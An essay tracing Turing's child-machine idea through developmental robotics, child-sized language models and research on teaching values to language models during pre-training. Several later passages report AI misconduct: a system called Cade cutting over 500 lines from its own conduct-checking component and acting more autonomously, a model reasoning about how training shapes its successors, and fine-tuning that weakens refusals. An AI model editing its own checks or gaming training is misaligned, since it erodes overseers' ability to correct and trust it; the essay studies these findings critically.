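| Education process | Post-training, plus the choice of text for pre-training | Partly. Programs now do much of the teaching |
| Other experience | Pre-training on text that nobody wrote to teach a machine | Doubtful, because developers select the text |
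| Reward and punishment signals | Reinforcement learning | Well, though it comes late in the training |
| Unemotional channels | Documents, sample answers and users' instructions | Well, but the model learns to read them without rewards |
| Random element | Random starting numbers, shuffled texts and some chance in the choice of each word | Well |
| Experimenter's selection among designs | Developers train small models, compare their scores and enlarge the best design | Well, and faster than Turing could have expected |

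The biggest difference from Turing's plan is the order of teaching. Turing wanted to start with rewards and use them to teach a language. A language model first learns language by predicting text, and developers begin to reward it when it can already converse. They don't have to use rewards to teach it the words of "Casabianca", the poem in Turing's example, because it has very probably read them already.

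Developers have also found that they can compare designs by training small models on less text, instead of training every candidate at full size. The computation needed to train a model grows roughly in proportion to its size multiplied by the amount of text. A model with a hundredth of the size and a hundredth of the text therefore needs about a ten-thousandth of the computation, and a developer could try a thousand such designs with a tenth of the computation needed for one full-sized model. However, the design that works best in a small model may not work best in a large one.

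### Whether pre-training is an education

Turing listed education separately from other experience among the things that form a mind, but he did not say exactly how the two differ. In about 1951, he suggested that a "suitable selection of the experiences" would speed up a machine's development, and that this "might be called 'education'" (Gonçalves, 2024, *Passed the Turing Test*). By that standard, pre-training is at least partly an education, because developers remove spam and duplicate pages and decide how much of the text should be computer code, science or conversation.

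Turing's remarks about Helen Keller suggest one way in which pre-training differs from his plan. He thought education was possible as long as teacher and pupil could communicate in both directions. In pre-training, the model predicts each word and then receives the correct one. A teacher who saw a pupil keep making the same mistake would change the lesson, but the training text stays the same whatever the model gets wrong.

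In 1948 Turing had used a broader word, *interference*, for anything that changes a machine from outside. He thought people were subject to a great deal of it, and wrote in a passage quoted by Proudfoot that sights and other stimuli "themselves constitute a form of interference". Pre-training certainly counts as interference. It resembles leaving a child in a library stocked by a teacher, except that the child cannot choose which book to open. Post-training is closer to ordinary teaching, because the feedback depends on what the model produces.

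### How much teaching it takes

Turing guessed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child. His guess was far too low if the work is measured by the amount of language. The psychologist Laura Schulz, quoted in *What Children Can Teach Us About Building Better AI* (2025), an article from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, likened the difference between GPT-4's training data and a child's to the population of Tokyo "versus this room". If the room held 150 people and Tokyo has 14 million, the ratio is about 93,000 to one.

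A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose a child hears 20,000 words a day for fifteen years:

20,000 × 365 × 15 = 109,500,000 words

The next table uses this figure as one childhood. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the figures for two of the models. The ten trillion is a round number for a large recent model.

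| Learner | Words in the training text | Childhoods |
|---|---|---|
| The child-sized model of Padovani and colleagues | 10 million | 0.09 (about 16 months) |
| RoBERTa, an older language model | 30 billion | About 270 |
| A large recent model | 10 trillion | About 91,000 |

The comparison slightly favors the child, because words are only part of what a child takes in. A child also sees, touches and moves things, and starts with whatever evolution has built in.

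Turing's guess, however, was about the amount of work. People wrote most of the ten trillion words in a model's training text for other reasons, and computers deliver them to the model. The human labour goes into designing the model, collecting the text and preparing the later lessons. A company with 3,000 employees does 3,000 years of work in one year, as much as Turing's sixty programmers would have done in fifty, although its staff also do many other things. Turing's guess was much too low for the amount of experience, but developers can copy an educated model as often as they like, whereas every human child has to start school from the beginning.

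### Robots with a childhood

In 1948 Turing considered building a robot with machinery in place of every part of a man. He called this "probably the 'sure' way of producing a thinking machine", but gave up the idea. Rodney Brooks took up a similar plan in the 1990s with a robot called Cog, which Proudfoot describes as closely matching Turing's sketch. Cog had a head, torso, arms and hands, with cameras and microphones for senses, and its "brain" was separate from its body. Many people helped train it to reach for objects and play with toys, so its engineers often did not know quite what was going on inside it.

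Cog was an early example of *developmental robotics*, in which researchers try to give a robot an infant's abilities in roughly the order infants acquire them. A robot might learn to detect faces, then to look where somebody else is looking, and eventually to distinguish its own beliefs from other people's. Javier Movellan's robot toddler, Diego-san, learned to reach for objects and bring them to its mouth. It made vigorous movements when an object was far away and its "mother" was present, and more precise ones when the object was close. Movellan regards this as the very beginning of gesturing.

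Researchers did not always let the robots learn for themselves. Movellan's group found that four-month-old babies time their smiles to get the most smiling from their mothers for the least smiling of their own. The group then programmed this timing into Diego-san, and people responded to the robot as the mothers had to the babies. The experiment tested a theory about babies, but Diego-san did not learn the skill. A robot head in the same laboratory, made to look like Einstein, is closer to Turing's idea because it learned to smile by starting with random facial movements.

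Proudfoot also doubts that such robots smile at all. A smile is part of a wider pattern of behaviour, such as being pleased to see friends and not enemies. Cynthia Breazeal's robot Kismet, which had a childlike face, made only the facial movement, though people spoke baby talk to it and apologised for disturbing it. In 2017 Proudfoot judged that developmental robotics was still far from matching an infant's social intelligence. Turing would probably have objected to the dimples too, since he thought attempts to copy the human body would have "something like the unpleasant quality of artificial flowers".

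### A kindergarten made of text

A plan from Facebook's AI laboratory kept the schooling and dropped the body. Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni (2015), in *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence*, acknowledged a large debt to Turing's 1950 paper and proposed a simulated "kindergarten" with three participants:

- the Learner, which starts with only very elementary skills;
- the Teacher, a fairly simple program that sets tasks, gives help and hands out rewards of 1 or −1;
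- the Environment, a grid containing things like apples, walls and water, which the Learner explores by typing commands.

In an early lesson, the Teacher tells the Learner to give the order "I move". The Learner first types gibberish, then addresses the right participant but types gibberish after the address. It earns a reward only when it types the correct command. With its address and punctuation, the command has eleven characters. If the keyboard has 30 characters, there are 30¹¹ strings of that length, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁶, so the Learner would practically never find the right one by chance. The plan therefore starts with easier lessons, in which the Teacher rewards the Learner for repeating single characters and then words. By the time the Learner has to give an order, it can copy the command from the Teacher's message.

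The Teacher then uses what the Learner knows to teach it more. It tells the Learner to "move and move", rewards it, and says that this is called "move two times". After that, the Teacher can use the new phrase alone. Later the Teacher names only a goal, such as finding an apple, and the Learner can ask how to achieve it. Like Turing, Mikolov and colleagues expected a snowball effect, so that later lessons would need much less coaching. They also planned free periods in which the Learner could explore without a task.

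Mikolov and colleagues make one mistake about Turing in their roadmap. They say that he expected programmers to write most of the child machine, and cite his estimate of sixty people working for fifty years. That estimate was for programming the adult mind directly, which Turing wanted to avoid. His plan was therefore closer to theirs than they thought.

Language models soon reached many of the roadmap's goals, but in almost the opposite order. The Learner was supposed to master simple commands, then learn to read, and only then use the internet. A language model reads a large part of the internet first and is schooled afterwards. Mikolov and colleagues also preferred a machine that grows as it learns, and were unsure whether a very large machine of fixed size could develop the right structure. Language models usually have a fixed size. Developers found a method that needed no carefully ordered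 lessons, though this does not show that the kindergarten would have failed.

### Training on a child's share of language

Since 2023, researchers in the BabyLM challenge have trained language models on amounts of text closer to what a child receives. In 2025, Padovani and colleagues entered a model with 135 million parameters, trained on 10 million words from CHILDES, a collection of transcripts of conversations with children. Each training example was three consecutive turns of conversation involving at least two speakers. For example, a child might say "all gone", the mother might ask where the kitty is, and the child might repeat "all gone".

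They then tried to make the model a better conversationalist in two ways. In *direct preference optimisation*, training uses pairs of replies, one suitable and one unsuitable, and makes the suitable one more likely relative to the other. The suitable replies came either from real children or from a larger language model imitating a child, and the unsuitable ones were random. In the other method, a form of reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own reply to something a caregiver had said and received a numerical reward. The experimenters tried four ways of setting the reward, all based on larger models' evaluations.

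The table gives the percentage of correct choices in one conversation test and two grammar tests. In the conversation test, the model has to choose a child's real reply over a random reply with the same number of words. In the grammar tests, it has to choose a correct sentence over an incorrect one. Guessing would score 50% in each test.

| Version of the model | Conversation | Grammar | Grammar, children's vocabulary only |
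|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 64.3 | 56.1 | 65.5 |
| Preferences, real children's replies | 68.4 | 55.6 | 64.8 |
| Preferences, imitated replies | 64.9 | 55.5 | 62.7 |
| Reward for using the same words as a larger model | 62.0 | 55.1 | 62.5 |
| Reward for a similar meaning | 61.1 | 56.4 | 64.7 |
| Reward from marks out of five | 60.6 | 55.3 | 65.2 |
| Reward for replies a larger model finds likely | 63.7 | 55.1 | 63.7 |
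| The organisers' comparison model | 58.1 | 72.2 | 77.7 |

Training with real replies improved the model's conversation scores, while training with each of the four rewards lowered them slightly. With about 8,000 test pairs, a score could easily move by half a point by chance, so the smallest drop may not be real, but the others probably are. Neither method usefully improved grammar. The comparison model, which had trained on a wider mixture of texts, was much better at grammar but worse at conversation.

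These results agree with Turing's view that rewards are a poor way to convey information, since the preference method shows the model the words of a good answer while a reward gives it only a number. But they are weak evidence against rewards in general. Padovani and colleagues called the work a pilot study and did not search extensively for the best settings, and some of the reward training was unstable. The caregiver's words in the lessons also came from old transcripts, so no caregiver responded to what the model said.

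Other models trained on a child's share of text have done better on simple grammar. Padovani and colleagues describe BabyBERTa, which trained on 5 million words of speech to children and equalled RoBERTa, which trained on 30 billion, on the grammar test limited to children's vocabulary. But similar models have failed to learn how English forms questions. To turn "the boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is" to the front. Models trained on CHILDES tended to favour a rule based on word order, such as moving the first "is", which gives "is the boy who smiling is happy?" At least with present methods, a child's share of text is therefore enough to learn only some of grammar.

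### Starting like a baby

The cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum thinks the problem with today's AI is where its learning starts. He told an audience at MIT that it "can start very dumb and become very smart", while people are intelligent from the beginning, first about simple things and then about harder ones. He wants to build a machine that starts with basic models of the world, learns by interacting with it, and acquires language later. His colleague Jacob Andreas suggested that language models may be built backwards, because they learn from what people have written and skip the learning a child does before language.

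Tenenbaum's main argument is that a human child is the only system we know of that reliably grows into full human intelligence from less. This is a good reason to study children, because it shows that such a route exists, but it does not show that engineers can find it or that other routes will fail. He also expects a machine that learns this way to have fewer strange gaps in its knowledge. As an example, he showed a distorted image of the word "uncertainty", which a model had confidently read as "CAPTCHA", the name for tests that use such images. One old mistake is weak evidence about the models of 2026, though his general prediction could still be right.

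MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reports that a group led by Vikash Mansinghka built a system that succeeded in 98 per cent of trials on a set of tasks based on infant development. The system worked out what a character wanted by reasoning backwards from its actions. A machine that can do this from the start has a longer child programme than Turing hoped for.

In *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation*, Baek, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to get a machine to invent its own basic ideas. The paper opens with Turing's question about simulating a child's mind. Their program, NEO, receives pairs of observations, such as a grid before and after an object has moved. It has to explain each change as a series of basic operations, which it also has to discover.

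Suppose the object moved left, left and up. NEO works out a program from this one example, then applies it to an object that starts somewhere else. A system that has only memorised the final picture will fail. In the hardest version of the test, NEO trained on a third of the possible combinations of up to three moves. It was right about 93 per cent of the time on new combinations of the same length and 85 per cent on longer ones, of up to eight moves. A rival system that treated each whole change as a single unit scored zero on both.

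Training favours short explanations by multiplying NEO's error by a fixed factor for every extra step. In one comparison, setting this factor to 1.2 reduced NEO's success on new combinations from 98 to 16 per cent, because it began to treat several moves as one.

Arithmetic was harder, because to explain how 73 became 273,750, NEO had to find a multiplication by 2, one by 3 and four by 5. On problems with four to six multiplications, its first explanation gave the right result for another number only 2 to 4 per cent of the time. When it sampled 1,024 possible explanations and chose the one with the most support, it succeeded 52 to 71 per cent of the time, depending on its training. This sampling is a good example of the random search that Turing recommended.

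Baek and colleagues take Turing to have meant that AI should aim to understand how a mind develops from its earliest stages. Turing's own reason for proposing a child machine was more practical, to save programmers' time. NEO also has no teacher, rewards or language, so it corresponds to the "other experience" on Turing's list, not to education. So far it has worked only on artificial tasks with a small number of basic operations.

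### Passing the test without a childhood

Gonçalves argues that language models can pass Turing's test, but are not the child machines that Turing expected to pass it. Gonçalves reads the imitation game as a thought experiment rather than a contest with interrogators, and asks whether today's models provide what Turing would have considered an adequate proof that machines can be intelligent. In about 1951, Turing said that a sufficiently elaborate machine could do well in any range of tests, but that this would hardly prove that machines can be intelligent. He thought a machine that learned from experience would be much more impressive. Language models have a fairly simple design and owe most of their ability to learning, so Gonçalves thinks they provide adequate proof.

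Gonçalves argues that language models must do more than repeat memorized text, because memory alone could not sustain a long conversation. The machine would have to store an answer to every possible sequence of remarks. If a speaker has only ten sensible choices for each word, half a minute of speech (about 80 words) allows 10⁸⁰ possible conversations, about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe.

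Gonçalves also compares the sudden appearance of some abilities in larger models with Turing's atomic pile, where a disturbance keeps growing once the pile is big enough. The comparison is rather loose, because Turing was describing how one idea leads to others in a mind. The suddenness may also come partly from how people mark the answers, since steady improvement can look sudden when only a fully correct answer counts. In Turing's 1950 paper, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, which is 105,721. If a model gets each of the six digits right half the time, it gets the whole sum right less than 2 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent accuracy per digit, it gets the sum right 26 per cent of the time, and at 95 per cent accuracy, it does so 74 per cent of the time.

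Gonçalves thinks the models lack the natural development of a child. They learn inefficiently and use enormous amounts of power, while Turing took the human cortex, which uses little energy, as his model. The point about learning is well founded, but the evidence that Turing cared about power is thinner. Part of it is a 1925 letter, written when he was twelve or thirteen, in which he said he liked to make things "with the least waste in energy".

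### Whether algorithms can supply reflection

González Fernández (2025), in *The Feasibility of Turing's Child-Machine*, makes a more basic objection, that no child machine could ever grow up. He aims it mainly at classical AI, which works by explicit rules, but it would apply equally to language models, since they too run on algorithms. The argument has four steps:

1. A thinking adult mind can reflect critically on what it is doing, and this requires introspection.
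2. Anyone or anything can carry out an algorithm without introspection or insight.
3. Introspection therefore cannot come from running algorithms.
4. Turing's child machine learns only by running algorithms, so it cannot become a thinking adult mind.

To show that algorithms need no insight, González Fernández describes a drunken, barely conscious neighbour who finds the right key by trying each one on the ring until the door opens. Algorithms do not need insight, but it does not follow that no algorithm can produce it. People have insight even though their nerve cells need none to fire.

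To close this gap, González Fernández uses the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room. Searle imagines himself in a room, following English instructions for matching Chinese symbols. People outside think the room contains a Chinese speaker, but Searle knows by introspection that he understands no Chinese. Critics reply that the whole system might understand Chinese even if Searle does not. Searle answers that he could memorise the instructions and do everything in his head, and would still not understand. But this shows only what Searle can find by introspection, and the critics never claimed that he would find the system's understanding that way. González Fernández concedes in a note that the Chinese room raises a reasonable doubt about machine understanding but may not refute it.

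He gives a clearer test with a machine told to find two odd numbers that add up to an odd number. It will search forever, he argues, because it cannot step back and see that the problem has no solution. This would be true of a machine that only tried examples. But another program could also look for a proof, and this one is short:

(2*a* + 1) + (2*b* + 1) = 2(*a* + *b* + 1)

The sum is always even, so the program can stop.

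AI systems can now prove that a search is hopeless in much harder problems. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) includes a model's proof that five colours are not enough to colour the plane if points exactly one unit apart must have different colours. Trying colourings one at a time could not settle this, because there are infinitely many. The proof had to rule them all out together, which can be done by methods such as finding a finite set of points for which five colours already fail. González Fernández thought an algorithm could not show that a search was hopeless in this way.

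He also returns to the mathematical argument that Turing answered in 1947. His example is the halting problem, the task of working out whether a program will ever stop, and he follows the physicist Roger Penrose in saying that solving it takes conscious insight. This would separate people from machines only if people could answer in cases where every machine fails, and nobody has shown that they can.

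Recent mathematics makes it hard to believe González Fernández's further claim that critical thinking has an imaginative side that no mechanical process can supply. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) says that AI had made significant autonomous contributions to research mathematics by July. In October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given to a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63 per cent of the 372 were full solutions and only 21 per cent were counterexamples, which one might expect to find by searching through cases. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer called two of the solutions "deeply creative". They applied a trick from Sauer's own work to two almost unrelated problems.

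In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) wrote in December that AIs, or people with heavy help from AI, had solved dozens of open problems in the previous few months. One was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November while working with internal Claude models. One clear case of imaginative work by an algorithm is enough to refute a claim that there can be none, even though people helped with some of these results and OpenAI's model made no progress on about nine in ten of the problems it received in October.

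None of this shows that the models have conscious experiences, which González Fernández considers part of introspection. Machines can already do some of what introspection requires if he means only noticing a bad method and finding a better one. If he thinks it must also involve conscious experience, he needs a further argument that an adult mind, in Turing's sense, could not do its work without that experience.

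Turing suggested that late in a machine's education, its memory might come to include parts of its own earlier states, a mechanical kind of introspection in which it would "begin to remember what its thoughts had been". A language model does something similar when it writes out its reasoning, reads it back and abandons an approach that is not working, as long as the written record is accurate.

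## From teaching abilities to raising values

Turing wanted education to make a machine intelligent, and he thought the machine would have to learn obedience in the process. He wrote almost nothing about what values it should have. In 1950 he described learning as a search for behaviour "which will satisfy the teacher", and the orders his teacher gives are about homework and logic. He later expected teachers to curb a machine's tantrums, but a pupil can behave well without having good values. The imitation game does not test for values either. If the interrogator asks whether it is all right to cheat a blind shopkeeper, the machine has to answer as a decent person would, but it could do so without caring about shopkeepers.

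Later authors added that children get values as well as abilities from their upbringing, so the right upbringing might also give a machine values. This argument has four premises.

| Premise | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Upbringing gives children their values | Evidence that the values do not come mainly from what children are born with |
| Training can do the same for a machine | The machine must have whatever makes a child respond to upbringing, or a substitute for it |
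| The pupil learns the values its teachers intend | Teachers must settle on some values, and their lessons must not teach others by accident |
| The values last | They must survive later training, greater ability and the absence of the teacher |

Turing said that a mind is formed by its initial state, its education and its other experience. A child's values could come from any of these, and this is the weakest point in the argument. Honest parents may have honest children, but parents and children also share genes and neighbours. If children are born inclined to care about the people who look after them, parents who teach kindness are building on an inclination that a network of random numbers lacks.

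In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom took Turing's child machine to be one that has a fairly fixed design and accumulates content. He contrasted it with a "seed AI", which could also improve its own design. Later in the book he considered letting a machine acquire values from experience, as people do. He thought the human process would be hard to copy because it probably depends on inborn dispositions that evolution produced. A machine with different dispositions could draw quite different values from the same experiences. If it could redesign itself, it might also change how it acquires values, or stop acquiring them.

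### Rules of conduct

The passage in Turing's 1950 paper that bears most directly on values is about traffic lights. Suppose drivers have a rule to stop at red and go at green, and a fault makes both lights appear together. A driver may decide it is safest to stop, but that decision could cause another problem later. Turing concluded that providing rules of conduct for every eventuality "appears to be impossible".

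Developers who give a machine a list of rules should expect cases that the list does not settle. In those cases the machine will need something else to guide it, such as an understanding of what the rules are for. The AI company Anthropic moved toward this in January 2026, when it replaced a list of principles for its Claude models with a new constitution that explains the reasons for them and keeps a few firm rules.

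Turing's point that rules cannot cover every eventuality also applies to lessons. Upbringing helps only if the pupil extends the lessons to new cases roughly as the teacher would have. Turing did not say that upbringing would fill the gap left by rules, and he was not giving advice on how to make machines good. His point does not make rules useless. "Stop at a red light" works nearly all the time, and it is much easier to check whether a driver has obeyed it than whether a driver has good judgement.

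### Children of the mind

The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines "mind children", which is also the title of his 1988 book. In a passage quoted in Urbanomic's *After the Machine Child*, he expected them to grow from us, learn our skills and "share our goals and values". Moravec adds values to Turing's idea, but here he only predicts that machines will share ours. The passage doesn't explain how this would happen, and human children often don't share their parents' values.

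Sky Croeser and Peter Eckersley put the comparison to more practical use in 2019 by applying theories of parenting to AI. They drew especially on radical and queer theories about raising children whose experiences and aims will be very different from their parents'. The choice makes sense because machines will certainly be different from us, but it changes the goal. A parent who follows such a theory might regard a child with unexpected values as a success, since the aim is not to produce a copy.

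In *Mothers of AI?*, Heffernan criticises a story in which the fathers of AI produce children by programming them. Heffernan describes Turing as intent on "birthing" his child machine and contrasts him with Lovelace, who as a poet's daughter "more likely recognized the limits of rule-bound machines" and valued imagination and language. The claim about Lovelace is conjecture, and Lovelace herself suggested that the Analytical Engine might one day compose elaborate music.

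The criticism is stronger for upbringing. Turing's scheme of about 1951 has a mechanic and a schoolmaster but no parent. Most children learn a good deal about sharing and not hurting people before they meet a schoolmaster, largely from whoever feeds and comforts them.

### Model raising

*From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) turned the comparison with children into a five-part plan for training language models. Developers now do most of their work on values after pre-training. Aydin and colleagues call this "putting lipstick on a pig", because by then the model has already formed its habits from a mix of authors with every kind of outlook. They propose rewriting the training text so that the model learns values together with knowledge.

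| Element | Change to the training text | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First-person perspective | One continuing "I" observes everything | "Today I'm reading *Moby Dick*", followed by the novel |
| Lived experience | Facts come with an experience and a reaction to it | The "I" reads about a scientist who falsified data, and sees how one lie required more |
| Social interaction | The "I" takes part in conversations | A grandfather says that people will be kind to you if you are kind to them |
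| Ordered data | Simple material comes before complex material | Definitions of honesty, then historical corruption, then dilemmas in journalism and medicine |
| Early commitment | The text reflects the chosen values from the first token | Follows from the other four |

Aydin and colleagues expect the "I" to tie the model's skills, knowledge and values together, making it hard to use the skills against the values. They offered no experiments, but a later study makes part of this plausible. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), researchers trained ten models on immediate reactions that all came from a single belief about oneself, such as being incapable. They then used 96 situations written by clinicians to test for other effects that such a belief has in people, including on what they notice and how they explain events. All ten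 models chose answers reflecting the belief more often in these untrained areas, by 14 to 24 percentage points.

First-person text can therefore teach a model more than the text states. This is useful if the writers know which beliefs they are putting in, and a problem if they don't. The grandfather's lesson, for example, gives a self-interested reason for kindness. A model that adopted that reason might be kind only to people who could return the favour.

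An enormous amount of text would also have to be rewritten, and Aydin and colleagues would give this job to existing models. They admit that these models have only superficial values, but argue that the models behave well enough when nobody is trying to subvert them. If this worked, the student would hold the teacher's values, and its mistakes, more firmly than the teacher does.

Another difficulty is that companies may prefer a neutral base model they can adapt to many purposes. Aydin and colleagues doubt that a model trained without chosen values is neutral. They accept that model raising may not solve alignment alone, but would still want it as an extra layer of protection.

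They justify the comparison with children by pointing out that people are the only generally intelligent organisms anyone has ever aligned. This is a fair reason to study upbringing, though many people from loving homes still become criminals. Their article does not cite Turing, so it is safer to say that he anticipated model raising than that he inspired it.

### Formal Raising

*Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, October 2026) connected model raising with Turing's child machine. Values that a model absorbs from text are hard to inspect, so the paper proposed also writing some of them down as properties that a program can check, each with a priority. Developers would use the checks during training to choose lessons and examples, and after training to choose between actions. The proposal is close to Turing's child machine with built-in logic.

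In their main example, an attacker asks where somebody is. The system can tell the truth or give false information.

| Property | Priority | Tell the truth | Give false information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of life | 100 | Violated | Satisfied |
| Truthfulness | 50 | Satisfied | Violated |

The program counts each action's violations at the highest priority and moves to the next priority only if the counts are equal. At priority 100, telling the truth has one violation and lying has none, so the program chooses to lie. It still records that the lie violates truthfulness. The order of the priorities permits lying to save a life, so nobody had to write an exception for it.

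Adding a third action changes the result. If the system could refuse to answer without putting the person in danger, refusing would tie with lying at priority 100 and beat it at 50. The program can only choose from the actions it receives, so it will lie whenever nobody has given it a better option.

The priorities are also strict, in that one violation at 100 outweighs any number at 50. Drechsler and Plump treat non-discrimination as a hard rule, which the program checks before it looks at any priority. As written, the program would let someone die rather than save them by a discriminatory choice. Drechsler and Plump present this order only as an illustration, and an institution that disliked it could see what it was and change it.

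The method can also handle Turing's traffic lights, but only partly. If "stop at red" and "go at green" have the same priority, then stopping and going each violate one rule, and the program reports that it cannot decide. This is more honest than an arbitrary choice, but it doesn't tell a driver what to do.

Drechsler and Plump wrote a working program, but it does not test the difficult parts of their proposal. They labelled the actions by hand, including the fact that telling the truth would endanger a life. A real system would have to work this out from a conversation with a stranger who probably would not admit to being an attacker. They accept that a correct comparison can still lead to the wrong action if the labels are wrong. They also did not train a model, so the program provides no evidence that checks of this kind would give a model better values.

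### Loosening control as the pupil matures

In *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, Mossakowski and Grass (2026) argue that people should reduce their control over AI as it develops. By a *subject* they mean, roughly, an entity that thinks for itself, forms its own norms and has first-person awareness of its own mind. They propose "autonomy-supporting parenting", in which developers start with strong guidance and gradually hand decisions over to the system, beginning in limited areas. Developers would negotiate with the system, for example by considering its preferences when setting rewards and by discussing updates with it instead of announcing a shutdown. The aim is for the system to hold its own values rather than merely comply.

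Mossakowski and Grass contrast this with Turing's view of education, which they wrongly describe as "teaching and learning through rewards and punishments only". In the paper they cite, Turing made rewards and punishments only a part of teaching and added his unemotional channels, as Drechsler and Plump correctly report. Mossakowski and Grass also write that he left trial and error entirely to the experimenter, but he wanted the machine itself to search for satisfactory behaviour, partly at random. A better contrast would be that Turing's additional channels carried orders, so his teacher still wanted obedience, whereas Mossakowski and Grass want a pupil that can work out norms for itself.

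They argue mainly that permanent control is risky because it has to succeed every time, and one failure could be catastrophic. If people hand over authority gradually, the early failures will happen while the system is still weak enough for them to recover. Their testable predictions are that systems raised this way should deceive less, exploit their reward signals less, and make better decisions in situations that neither their training nor their rules covered.

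The argument works only if we can tell when a system has earned more freedom. A system with good values will behave well under supervision, but so will one whose goal is to end the supervision. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, reported in October 2026 that a language model sometimes reasons about how its behaviour in training will shape later models. Parents have the same difficulty judging a teenager, but a grown child joins a society of people with about the same powers, who can usually restrain one bad adult. They may not be able to restrain a very capable machine. Mossakowski and Grass admit that its values might be incompatible with ours.

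Their practical evidence is one system, called Cade, which runs on Anthropic's Claude and emailed them after they released an earlier version of the paper. It consists of several agents with names such as Ego, Id and Superego, after Freud's model of the mind. At first its operator had to approve everything it did in the outside world. Within about three months, it was writing and sending emails on its own.

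Cade also kept a log of times when its trained habits conflicted with its stated positions. It gave way without noticing in six of seven cases and held its position in the other. It reported having cut more than 500 lines from the Superego, the part that checks its conduct. Most of this comes from Cade's own account, though the operator confirmed how the system is built. Mossakowski and Grass call the project an initial proof of concept and leave open whether Cade has values of its own. The project shows that an operator can loosen control in stages, but without a comparison, it cannot show that doing so improved the system's values.

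### Experiments with early values

Several groups have tested whether values, or at least good behaviour, last better if developers introduce them early. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and based their design partly on how children learn about harmful things. They had a language model rewrite unsafe web pages in a gentler form. In one example, a parent explains to a child why an old postcard of a lynching is so sad. They also added conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and moral lessons in the style of educational websites.

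After ordinary safety training, all the models refused nearly every harmful request. Maini and colleagues then trained them on school mathematics, which has nothing to do with safety, and tested them again.

| Pre-training text | Harmful requests that succeeded after the mathematics |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Rewritten unsafe text added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
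| Moral lessons added | 20.0% |

The full method, which also tags harmful text and steers the model away from the tag as it writes, reduced the figure to 8.4 per cent. The model that had read only safe text did worst, so withholding harmful text seems to be a poor way to protect a model. Maini and colleagues think that the moral lessons began to teach the model principles. However, their test only measures how often harmful requests succeed. It shows that the refusals became more durable, which could happen without the model understanding the reasons for them.

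In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing values. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens and varied the AI-related text in the training data. Some models also received millions of invented documents, about 1 per cent of their text, in which AI systems behaved well or badly in difficult situations. The models then answered 4,174 questions, each with one good and one bad option. One question asks whether an AI that is designing its successor should make it loyal to its developers' aims or to its own. The table gives the percentage of bad choices before any post-training.

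| Text about AI | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45 | 40 |
| Mostly removed | 31 | 22 |
| Stories of bad behaviour added | 51 | 40 |
| Stories of good behaviour added | 9 | 6 |

The last column matters most, because those models were not trained on stories written for those questions and still chose well. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about good behaviour chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. The training on good behaviour also lowered the model's average score on tests of ability by about four points. However, choosing the better of two written options is a simple task, and people can do it without acting on their choice.

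These results support teaching values before post-training, but not necessarily from the start of pre-training. When Tice and colleagues added the good stories only in the last 1 per cent of training, using about a tenth as many invented documents, the post-trained model made 15.2 per cent bad choices, compared with 13.2 per cent when the stories were included throughout. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, also found that earlier was not always better. Models that generated text ordinarily were often safest when trained only on safe text for the first 20 to 60 per cent of pre-training, with rewritten unsafe material and refusals added after that. Adding this material from the start was best only for models that steered away from harmful tags when generating text.

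The best evidence for starting at the beginning comes from *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026), a study that included three of the five people who proposed model raising. The researchers inserted short first-person reflections, based on a written constitution, into about a tenth of the documents. Their larger models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens. One model was trained on the reflections throughout pre-training, and another on the same reflections only near the end.

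On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the reflections, the model that started early made the risky choice 19 percentage points less often than the model that started late, and 18 points less often than a model with no reflections, so the late reflections didn't help with these choices. In smaller models with less training, the advantage of starting early was only about 4 points. Reflections in the third person had little effect on how well the smaller models followed the constitution, which supports Aydin and colleagues' emphasis on the "I". Late reflections worked at least as well as early ones for resisting *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals.

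Minder and colleagues therefore disagree with Tice and colleagues about timing, but both may be right because they taught different things. The invented stories showed AI systems facing much the same kind of choice as the test, so teaching the stories shortly beforehand could work well, as a short course before an examination can. The reflections were comments on ordinary web pages, and the model had to apply their principles to a different kind of dilemma. Nobody has yet compared the two methods in the same model, and all these models are small by current standards.

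Values taught early can also fail to carry over to the finished assistant. In Minder and colleagues' experiment, the advantage on dilemmas appeared only if post-training used answers in the same reflective voice. Further training on chemistry lessons then weakened the values of every model, although those that had started early kept their lead. The chemistry training also raised the success rate of one set of harmful requests from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent. Mixing in one of the earlier safety examples for every twenty chemistry lessons brought the rate back to about 2 per cent.

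Whether a model keeps a value also depends on what it is taught afterwards. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), researchers gave models compassion for animals in a late stage of pre-training and then trained them further. Training in programming preserved the compassion, while training in helpfulness eroded it. The pattern held with two datasets and two training methods. Developers also want models to value helpfulness, so teaching one good value can weaken another.
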